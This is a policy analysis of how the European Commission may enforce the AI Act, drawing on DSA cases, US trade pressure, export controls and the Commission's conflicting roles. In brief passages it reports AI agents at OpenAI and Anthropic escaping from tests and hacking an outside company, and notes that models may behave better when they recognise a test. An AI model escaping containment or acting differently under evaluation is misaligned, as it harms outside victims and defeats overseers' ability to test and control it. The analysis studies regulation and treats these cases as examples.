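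The case against X's blue checkmarks was easier to prove because anyone with an account could see what a checkmark looked like and who could buy one. The original proceedings also covered suspected failures in content moderation, which are much harder to prove. By November 2026, the Commission had published no findings on those failures. If it follows the same pattern under the AI Act, its first fines will be for missing training summaries and late incident reports, well before it decides whether a provider's safety testing was good enough.

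### Grok

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation of X, over its recommender systems and Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the platform. Users had been asking Grok to undress real people in photographs. Some of the images may have been child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission then had no AI Act powers over xAI's model, so it used the DSA to examine X's conduct as a platform.

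Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please. AI developers could also limit their risk reports to suit themselves. A provider could report on a chatbot but leave out the more capable agent that its staff use in-house, and argue that the research exemption allowed this.

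The investigation has moved slowly. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed a Wired report that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website, five months after xAI had announced restrictions. By early December the Commission had announced neither preliminary findings nor interim measures.

### Cases that ended in commitments

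The Commission has closed DSA disputes by commitments slightly more often than by fines, four times against three.

The fastest case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and announced it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. On 5 August, three and a half months after opening proceedings, the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding.

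This is encouraging for the AI Office, but TikTok gave up only a side product, and nobody disputed the Commission's power to order interim measures. If the Commission asked a developer to hold back its leading model, the developer would have far more to lose and could argue that the Commission has no such power over it.

TikTok's other settlement took much longer. *X fined €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act* (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025) reports that the Commission opened that case in February 2024 and accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency on the day it fined X. Part of X's fine was for a similar problem with its advertising archive, but only TikTok offered a remedy, and it avoided a fine.

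On 30 November 2026 the Commission also settled with Meta over the tools for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes.

The cases that the Commission is reportedly preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic could end the same way, since agents escaping from tests are a loss-of-control problem and so a systemic risk. Both sides would have good reasons to settle, because the companies would avoid a fine and the Commission would avoid a court ruling, which might go against it, on whether the Act covers testing at all. A settlement would leave that question unresolved when the next incident occurs.

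A company can still be fined after the Commission accepts its commitments. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, monitored by a trustee, and on the same day issued preliminary findings on other points. Thirteen months later it fined the company €550 million.

### Fines for inadequate risk assessments

The two fines of 2026 are more relevant to advanced AI models than the fine on X, because both were for poor risk assessments. On 28 May the Commission fined Temu €200 million. Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail and included too little evidence about its own marketplace, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The AliExpress fine followed on 20 July. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) explains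 that the Commission examined staffing levels, how well detection systems worked and how the company dealt with rogue traders.

A developer's report could fail in the same way as Temu's. The developer might write that language models in general can help hackers and cite some published research, but never measure what its own model can do. The Temu decision gives the Commission an example of how to fine a company for that.

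Enforcement has also sped up, with the Commission issuing preliminary findings on at least seven dates in 2026, compared with five in the two previous years. Three rounds of findings concerned TikTok, including its protection of minors (MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026)) and the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Another three concerned Meta, most recently on 3 December over scam advertisements. The Commission also opened cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com.

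### How long an AI Act case might take

The dates in the Commission's record show how long each stage took. The table gives the length of five completed cases, in rounded months, and shows when an AI Act case opened on 1 February 2027 would end at the same pace.

| Case | Opening to preliminary findings | Findings to outcome | Total | Outcome | Same pace from February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
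| Temu | 9 | 10 | 19 | Fine | August 2028 |
| TikTok, advertising | 15 | 7 | 22 | Commitments | November 2028 |
| X | 7 | 17 | 24 | Fine | January 2029 |
| AliExpress | 15 | 13 | 28 | Fine | June 2029 |
| Meta, reporting tools | 18 | 13 | 31 | Commitments | September 2029 |

In the three cases that ended in a fine, the Commission took about ten months on average to issue preliminary findings and another 13 to impose the fine. At the same pace, an AI Act case opened on 1 February 2027 would reach preliminary findings in December 2027 and a fine in January 2029.

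The estimate assumes that the provider contests the case, that the Commission continues until it imposes a fine, and that the AI Office works as fast as the DSA teams. Three cases are a small sample, and they are probably faster than average because slower ones have not finished. The Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements 31 months after it opened the case, and findings on TikTok's main feed nearly 33 months after it opened its first case against the company. At Meta's pace, an AI developer would not receive preliminary findings until September 2029.

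A fine does not immediately change what a company does. Temu had three months to submit an action plan, a board of national regulators then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, five months after the fine. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its own plan and risks periodic penalties if it does not comply (MLex, *AliExpress gets record €550m EU fine for failures on illegal, counterfeit goods*, 2026).

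The AI Act could be quicker on this point, because an order under Article 93 does not have to wait for a fine. An order to mitigate a systemic risk would still have to wait for an evaluation, and the AI Office has not yet shown how fast it can do one.

Litigation would add years. If a provider challenged a fine imposed in January 2029 and the General Court took three years, which would not be unusual, the first judgment would come in early 2032 and could then be appealed.

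### What carries over

The first information requests under the AI Act look similar to early ones under the DSA. On 18 January 2024, five months after the DSA's duties began for the first large platforms, the Commission sent requests to 17 services. By November 2026 it had opened proceedings against only six of them, not necessarily over the same subject. It opened proceedings against AliExpress and TikTok within two months, but against Booking.com only after 33 months. Most of the 30 or more companies that received AI Act requests in August 2026 will probably not face a case, but a year or two of silence from the Commission would not mean that it had lost interest.

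The Commission will probably also split AI Act cases into parts, as it did with AliExpress and X under the Digital Services Act. It can settle one issue, fine the company for another and leave the rest open. This suits a small office, which can finish the straightforward part of a case while its engineers work on the technical part.

The AI Office has fewer people for this work than the DSA team. Christoph points out that the DSA team could also draw on years of experience in competition law, and that platforms' annual fees help pay for the team. A typical fine still took the team about two years. However, there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so the Office could put most of its lawyers on one case if no other problem arose at the same time.

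AI models also change much faster than the platforms in these cases. X was still selling checkmarks when the Commission fined it, two years after opening the case. Anthropic went from Mythos to Mythos 5 within months. An order in 2029 to fix a model from early 2027 might affect hardly any users. This is another reason to expect cases about a developer's procedures, such as how it assesses risks or isolates its tests, since a faulty procedure can carry over from one model to the next.

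Proof will usually be harder to obtain for AI models too. Part of the Temu case rested on mystery shopping, in which an independent organisation bought products and tested them, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). A second laboratory testing the same unsafe toy should also find it unsafe, but a model may answer the same dangerous question differently the next time, or behave better because it has recognised the test. For its preliminary findings against Meta on scam advertisements, the Commission also had complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Few outsiders can observe enough of what happens inside an AI laboratory to make similar complaints.

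The basic facts of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may be easier to prove than those in many DSA cases, because the incidents had outside victims and the companies disclosed much of what happened. It is harder to establish whether the AI Act applies to them.

### Too slow or too aggressive?

Civil society groups mostly complain that the Commission is slow. In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decision as long overdue. Vergnolle worries about the Grok case ending without serious consequences. Child abuse images are the clearest kind of illegal content, so she doubts that a Commission unable to act firmly on them could deal with disinformation or addictive design. She also questions the value of passing new bans when existing rules go unenforced.

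The rights of the defence explain only part of the delay. X needed time to respond to the findings of July 2024, but it hardly needed 17 months. The Commission threatened interim measures over rewards for watching videos but has announced none over Grok, and the reason is unclear. If an AI model posed an urgent danger, such a long delay would matter much more than the size of the eventual fine.

The companies and the US government object that the Commission is too aggressive. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and reportedly said it will appeal because the Commission took too little account of its improvements and voluntary commitments. The timing weakens this complaint. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that the fine was for conduct until at least June 2025, when the Commission accepted those commitments. Later improvements could show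 that AliExpress had begun to cooperate, but they could not undo the earlier breach.

An AI developer in the same position would have a better argument, because Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take binding commitments into account when it sets a fine. If the Commission accepted commitments from OpenAI on one part of a case and then fined it for another, as it did with AliExpress, it would have to explain how the commitments affected the amount.

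## Pressure from the United States

American objections to the EU's digital rules go well beyond the fine on X. Since February 2025 the US government has threatened tariffs, barred a former EU commissioner from the country and lobbied against the Code of Practice. Its main targets have been the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. Of the main measures below, only the April 2025 letter was aimed directly at the AI Act's rules for models.

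| Date | US measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | White House memorandum on foreign "extortion" of American companies | Digital taxes, DSA, DMA |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | Code of Practice |
| July 2025 and February 2026 | Reports by the House Judiciary Committee | DSA |
| 25 August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, DSA, DMA |
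| 16 December 2025 | Threat of fees or restrictions on European service companies | EU digital rules in general |
| 23 December 2025 | Visa bans on Thierry Breton and four others | DSA and work against online hate and disinformation |
| 24 July 2026 | Announcement of a trade investigation and tariff | Fines on American technology companies |

### Trade, visas and Congress

The EU and the United States published a joint statement on trade on 21 August 2025. It capped US tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, and both sides agreed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's only specific concession on digital rules was a promise not to introduce network usage fees, which large online services would pay to telecoms companies. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA.

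The two governments have disagreed about that vague promise ever since. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the agreement had "language about no discrimination against US digital actors" and was disappointed that the EU had not moderated its enforcement (Bloomberg, 2025, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*). The Trump administration also made easier digital rules a condition for cutting its 50% tariff on steel and aluminium, which the deal had left out (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026, *'We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US'*).

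Most of the tariff threats rely on Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against a country whose practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory, and harmful to American commerce, normally after an investigation of up to a year. Trump threatened to open a Section 301 investigation in September 2025 over a Google antitrust fine (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced an investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

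By early December, no formal notice opening that investigation was publicly known. In March, Greer's office opened a Section 301 case that covers the EU, but that case concerns excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

A tariff would mostly hurt European exporters outside the technology sector. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted in 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301. It gives carmakers and wine producers a reason to lobby the Commission about fines on Google. The December 2025 threat was more selective. Greer's office named European companies that could face restrictions, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

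The visa bans targeted five people. One was Breton, the commissioner for the internal market until 2024, whom US officials called the mastermind of the DSA. The other four work for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had also promoted the AI Act, but the US government's reasons for the bans concerned online speech. The Commission condemned the bans and asked for an explanation. The bans cannot undo anything Breton did, but they might worry serving officials who travel to the United States or hope to work there.

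The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed technology companies in February 2025 for their communications with foreign governments. The companies included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all of which develop AI models. The committee then published two reports that describe the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) as censorship. A similar subpoena could cover a developer's correspondence with the AI Office, and the Commission's promises of confidentiality would not bind Congress.

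In July 2026, 25 Republican members of Congress asked Trump to consider a Section 301 case. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) describes their letter as focused on the DMA, while *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the lawmakers wanted the case to cover the DSA too. Neither account mentions the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission was about to start enforcing.

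### Lobbying on the model rules

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several national governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The experts drafting the Code missed their 2 May deadline and finished it on 10 July. Members of the European Parliament complained that the Code had been weakened, but no public evidence connects this to the American letter. The drafters also had to consider comments from hundreds of other participants, and the final text kept the commitment to outside evaluators.

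American companies disagreed about the Code. Meta did not sign it. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. In June 2025, CCIA Europe, whose members include both companies, asked for a pause in applying the Act.

European companies also wanted a delay, which suggests that the campaign for one may not have been mainly American. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the duties of model providers. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, and the duties began on 2 August as planned.

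### Do the rules discriminate against American firms?

ITIF (2026), a US think tank that supports a trade case, quotes Trump as saying that digital taxes and market rules are designed to harm American technology and "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". In July 2026 Greer said that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. The Republican lawmakers object that the DMA covers Apple, Meta and Amazon but not the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress.

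The Commission replies that its rules target no country and aim for fair competition. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called them "democratically adopted" in a Bloomberg TV interview (*EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, Bloomberg, 2025). The DMA covers companies based partly on how many European users they have, so a neutral rule can still affect mostly American companies. However, the two largest DSA fines so far have gone to Temu and AliExpress, so Chinese companies have not escaped enforcement entirely.

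The AI Act's thresholds depend on training compute and capabilities, and the August information requests also went to European and Chinese developers. But American companies make most of the leading models, so the extra duties for systemic risk fall mainly on them. The first two companies that may face proceedings are also American. The Commission can cite the hacking incidents as its reason for choosing them, but this would be harder to defend if it ignored a similar incident at a Chinese or European developer.

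Some American politicians want similar rules at home. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 for an AI Safety Board, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill has not become law, but an American regulator might one day ask the same companies for much the same information.

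### Did the pressure change anything?

The strongest evidence that the EU gave way is the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, three months after the joint statement and amid open American complaints. Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025) reports that when Greer criticised the EU's enforcement the following month, European officials replied that they were only applying existing rules and had begun to delay or ease upcoming ones. Whatever the reasons for the delay, officials evidently found it useful in answering Washington.

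There were also good domestic reasons for the delay. Apart from the problems with standards and national authorities, European companies wanted more time. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules. The delay helps European manufacturers, banks and employers as well as American software companies. US pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the EU would quite possibly have delayed the rules anyway.

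The rules for general-purpose models are a better test of the claim that Brussels gave way on the AI Act, because they affect American developers most directly. The Omnibus did not change those developers' duties or delay the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August, a month after Trump's latest tariff threat. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Brussels gave way. However, most large American developers had by then signed the Code and spent a year preparing, so they had less reason to fight for a delay.

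Pressure could also affect the timing of individual cases, which would be harder to detect. In September 2025 Šefčovič reportedly delayed a Google antitrust fine for several days during trade talks, but the Commission then imposed it. In April 2026 Corlin and Tadeo reported that the EU had begun to stress cooperation with the US rather than fines on technology companies. Šefčovič offered a "digital dialogue" but said, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation". That month Greer said the two sides were discussing the DMA for the first time, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The talks brought no immediate relief on steel and did not prevent the Google fine in July.

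### Reactions to the first AI Act inquiries

As of 6 December 2026, the US was not publicly known to have made any threat over the August requests or the reported plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten days before the requests, the US government was pressing the EU about a different law, on the environmental and social effects of companies' supply chains (CNA, 2026, *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*). OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the reported proceedings, according to Stanciuc.

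The US government may not stay quiet. An information request places little burden on a company, and it is awkward for the US to attack a safety inquiry into agents that hacked an American company. A fine of hundreds of millions of euros would be much more like the cases that led to tariff threats.

Supporters of enforcement anticipated this before the powers took effect. In a July 2026 letter reported by Soares, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's leaders to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

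Those months overlap with a difficult stage in the trade deal. In June the member states' governments adopted two regulations that put the EU's tariff commitments into effect (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*). The European Parliament had secured a clause for suspending the concessions if the United States does not carry out its side of the deal by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. In late November the Commission was still telling the US to respect the 15% tariff cap and rejecting its claims of European overcapacity (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*).

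The Commission may therefore decide whether to open its first AI Act cases in the same weeks that it judges whether the United States has kept the deal. Waiting until January would not prove that trade was the reason, since the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies. An unexplained delay of many months would be more suspicious.

### Export controls as an obstacle to testing

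The US government can also limit what the AI Office learns about a model. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) described an "Americans-only order" that denied Europeans access. Both models ran on servers and were not available for public download, so the controls evidently affected the use of a model as well as copies of its weights.

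In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It offered easier terms to 18 allies, only ten of them in the EU. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but could introduce a similar one.

If the Commission ordered an American developer to let the Commission's testers read source code and work with the weights of an export-controlled model, the developer might need a US export licence. Keeping the code and weights on the developer's servers would reduce the risk of theft but might not avoid the need for a licence, because under US export rules, showing controlled source code or technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States.

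If the Commerce Department refused a licence, the developer would have to break either American or European law. It would almost certainly obey the American rules, because the people responsible for a wilful violation can face up to 20 years in prison, while breaking the AI Act can only lead to a fine for the company.

The Commission could still argue that a foreign law does not excuse the developer. Nuctech relied on Chinese law when it unsuccessfully contested the order for its emails. But a developer that had promptly applied for a licence and offered every form of access it legally could would have a much better case against a large fine. The Commission could also restrict the model because it could not check the model's safety. That would deprive European customers of the model without giving the AI Office the information it wanted.

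The Office could reduce the conflict by beginning with API access, which would be hard to refuse if European customers already had it. It could also hire American testers, who would not count as foreign nationals, though they might need a licence to send Brussels a report containing controlled technical details. A standing licence for EU evaluators would be more reliable and would suit the proposed digital dialogue, but the US government could use it as leverage in a trade dispute.

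The controls have not stopped all access by EU bodies so far. ENISA waited five months for Mythos 5 and received it more than two months after the June restrictions ended. Those restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so they account for little of the wait.

The controls would also do little to stop the AI Office from testing models whose weights are already public, or models developed and hosted in Europe. If the US government restricted only closed American models, the AI Office could end up examining Mistral's models more thoroughly than OpenAI's.

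## The Commission as promoter and regulator of AI

The Commission also has its own reasons to hesitate over a case. It wants Europe to produce more advanced AI, and DG CONNECT, the department that includes the AI Office, runs programmes to help European developers. Henna Virkkunen is the commissioner responsible for both promoting and regulating AI.

### The promotion programmes

In April 2025 the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan. The plan builds on InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion from public and private sources. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Apply AI strategy followed in October 2025, with about €1 billion to get companies and public services to use AI.

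Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the opening of bids on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's powers over models began. Press reports differ widely on the funding. BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion. This includes money from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, and the EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. Even that is about 110 times the AI Office's €9 million tender for safety tests, though chips cost far more than tests.

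The Office itself also combines promotion and regulation. Most of its units promote AI, and even its lead scientific adviser works on adoption as well as testing. The Office has invited European AI providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs, according to the European Commission.

### How the roles could collide

The gigafactories are meant for the kind of model that the Office has to supervise most closely. A developer training a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% efficiency, would pass the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk in about three days.

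Suppose a European developer trains its best model in one of these centres, and the Office then finds the developer's risk assessment inadequate. A fine or a restriction would hurt a company whose success the same department wants to show off, and might leave the centre without its main customer. Officials could spare the company within the rules by extending its deadlines, continuing talks instead of sending a formal request, or dealing with other cases first.

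The Commission might also penalise foreign companies unfairly in the belief that this would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warns of this in its policy brief *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), and considers the Act's idea of systemic risk vague enough to allow it.

Another conflict arises when the Commission rewrites the law it enforces. DG CONNECT led the Commission's work on the Digital Omnibus, so officials who may have to investigate a company also hear from it about which rules to relax. The Omnibus hardly changed the duties of model providers, but it gave the Office powers over AI systems. This fits a pattern described in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), in which the Commission welcomes centralised enforcement when it receives the powers but resists giving them to independent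 bodies. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the German MEP who wanted a larger AI Office, and Koomen is an independent analyst.

Fines are also a political decision, at least formally. The Commission's 27 members, one from each member state, decide by majority vote. If the AI Office proposed a fine on a French developer, the commissioners would vote on it while negotiating the EU's next long-term budget with France and the other member states. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission has an incentive to spare national champions when it needs their governments' support. France and Germany have already sought a higher compute threshold to protect their own firms.

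### Evidence of a conflict so far

The most public dispute concerns Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, whom the Commission appointed as its special envoy for industrial AI around the start of June 2026. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) notes that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules weeks earlier. Snabe also sat on a board at Google Cloud, and the AI Office supervises Google's models.

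According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the post is unpaid and lasts until 31 March 2027, and a prior assessment found no conflict of interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) adds that Snabe will suspend his role on several boards, including Google Cloud's. In a statement published with Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects that he owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Four civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026).

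Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier defended the appointment by saying that the envoy "is there for the other side", meaning innovation, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). The envoy has no announced role in enforcement, so the affair is evidence of how the Commission handles its advisers' conflicts of interest, but it does not show that the Office has favoured any model provider.

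The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) examined how the Commission prepared proposals on corporate sustainability (Omnibus I), migrant smuggling and farming, and found maladministration. It did not cover the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had called the proposals urgent and skipped impact assessments and public consultations. For Omnibus I, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The Commission has since proposed that "political context" can make a law urgent, which the Ombudsman considers too vague. Under that test, the Commission could probably treat any proposal to help European AI companies compete as urgent.

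The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three inquiries on AI that the Ombudsman had open in the spring of 2026. None was about the Digital Omnibus. One concerned energy data and the Code of Practice. The Ombudsman closed it on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on such data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

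Outside critics make similar complaints about the Digital Omnibus package, which also includes proposals on data and privacy. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* objects that the Commission produced no proper impact assessment and listened disproportionately to industry. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the estimated savings one-sided and warns that looser rules could entrench large foreign companies. If they did, the package might fail even as industrial policy.

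Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that almost all political groups in the European Parliament criticised the package in February 2026 and warned against weakening protections in favour of large technology companies. Parliament still approved the changes to the AI Act by July. Its complaints about enforcement have focused more on the DSA. Bruegel reports that in November 2025 the Socialists and Democrats sought a committee of inquiry into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the DSA.

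No public evidence suggests that the AI Office treated European providers differently in the 2026 information requests. But the Commission has not published which providers received which questions or what deadlines it set, and it is not known whether any of the providers it did not ask the safety questions were European. The Commission could publish the number of requests, extensions and follow-ups by region, which would let outsiders check for bias without naming any provider.

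Bruegel found no evidence, as of March 2026, that the Commission had wrongly enforced the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. It was too early to judge enforcement against general-purpose models, because the Commission's powers over them had not yet begun. Bruegel adds that it is hard to detect when the Commission distorts enforcement by not acting, because outsiders rarely know enough to say that it should have opened a case.

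### What limits the conflict now

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the Court of Justice can remove one who does. The Act's compute thresholds are the same for every provider. The scientific panel, whose members publicly declare their interests, can issue an alert about a European model as easily as an American one.

These protections work better against excessive enforcement than against leniency. A provider can challenge a fine in court, but it usually cannot escape one by showing that the Commission ignored a competitor's breach. Someone who thinks the Commission should have pursued that competitor will struggle to get a court to hear the case. The Ombudsman can examine such inaction, but her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

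The Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but sets no equivalent institutional requirement for the AI Office. Zenner and Koomen see the same imbalance across EU digital law, where independence is a legal obligation for some national regulators but not for the Commission.

### The case for keeping the roles together

People who enforce a law learn where it fails, and can use that knowledge when the Commission amends it. Bruegel considers this especially important for AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission then proposed amendments before the Act fully applied. Bruegel concludes that an independent enforcer is not advisable for the AI Act for now, because the benefit would not make up for the Commission's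 loss of expertise.

The promotion programmes also bring officials into contact with developers, particularly small ones that have never dealt with a regulator. A company that wants computing time or customers has a reason to explain its plans to them early. The AI Office has so few engineers that dividing them between an agency and a policy team could leave both understaffed.

Policy coherence is a weaker argument for having the Commission both promote and regulate AI. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the teams for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, although they all work for the Commission.

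### The case for an independent agency

Bruegel uses a game to explain how independence could help against foreign threats. If the EU enforces its rules against an American company, the EU gains B. If the US retaliates, the EU loses D, which is larger than B. When the US credibly threatens to retaliate, the EU can therefore expect a net loss of D − B from enforcing and zero from holding back, so a Commission that is free to choose will hold back. If an agency has to enforce regardless, the threat no longer changes the outcome, and carrying it out only costs the US money. Independence would also help when a European government offers its support on the budget in return for leniency, because the Commission could no longer grant it.

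Independence would not stop the threats. Bruegel notes that the US State Department threatened Britain in January 2026 over an investigation of X by Ofcom, an independent regulator. The game also leaves out the US option of pressing the EU to change the law itself.

The research Bruegel reviews moderately supports regulatory independence. A study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other studies found that the benefit disappears when governments keep control in practice. Bruegel also cites a finding that American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement against banks that lobbied them. Some of those regulators are formally independent, so the finding is as much a warning about independent agencies as an argument for them.

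Bruegel, like Zenner and Koomen, takes the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) as a model. The EU established AMLA in 2024 to supervise 40 large financial groups directly.

| | AI Office | AMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on fines | The 27 commissioners | An executive board with a chair and five full-time members |
| Removal of decision-makers | Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission | The chair only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job |
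| Funding | EU budget | Includes fees from the financial sector |
| Staff | 72 in the two units that supervise models | Slightly more than 400 planned |
| Also promotes the industry | Yes | No |

Zenner and Koomen propose a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's planned enforcement teams. It would enforce the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act's rules for models, and could inspect premises and interview people. Fees from the companies it supervises would help pay for it. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the same powers. Zenner and Koomen note that CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would supervise.

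Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, the Commission would still decide which models have systemic risk. It could therefore protect a favoured developer by accepting the developer's argument that its model posed no such risk. The extra safety duties for that model would then end, and the agency would have nothing to enforce under Article 55.

### What separation would require in law

To move the powers over model providers to a separate agency, the EU would have to amend the AI Act, because Article 88 gives them exclusively to the Commission. It would also have to pass a law creating the agency. Zenner and Koomen want to convert HaDEA, an existing agency that manages EU health and digital funding, and move its programmes elsewhere. This would also take new legislation, because agencies of HaDEA's type may only run EU programmes and cannot fine companies.

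The main constitutional obstacle to an agency for the AI Act is the *Meroni* doctrine, from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. It allows EU institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. In a 2014 case about short selling, the Court relaxed the doctrine to allow some discretion within precise limits and subject to judicial review. Bruegel thinks an agency would have a fairly low risk of breaching the doctrine, because the enforcer mostly checks whether products conform to set requirements. Checking whether a developer has provided a training summary fits that description, but deciding whether it has done enough about loss of control takes much more judgement, so the law would probably need to define the standard more precisely than Article 55 does.

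Political resistance may be harder to overcome. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* reports that MEPs proposed a more independent AI Office during the negotiations on the Act, but stopped a little short of a full agency, which conservative members had opposed because of its cost. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that national governments have been unwilling to give up powers or pay for a new body. But there is some interest in a single EU digital regulator, which ministers from 13 member states discussed in October 2025, according to Bruegel.

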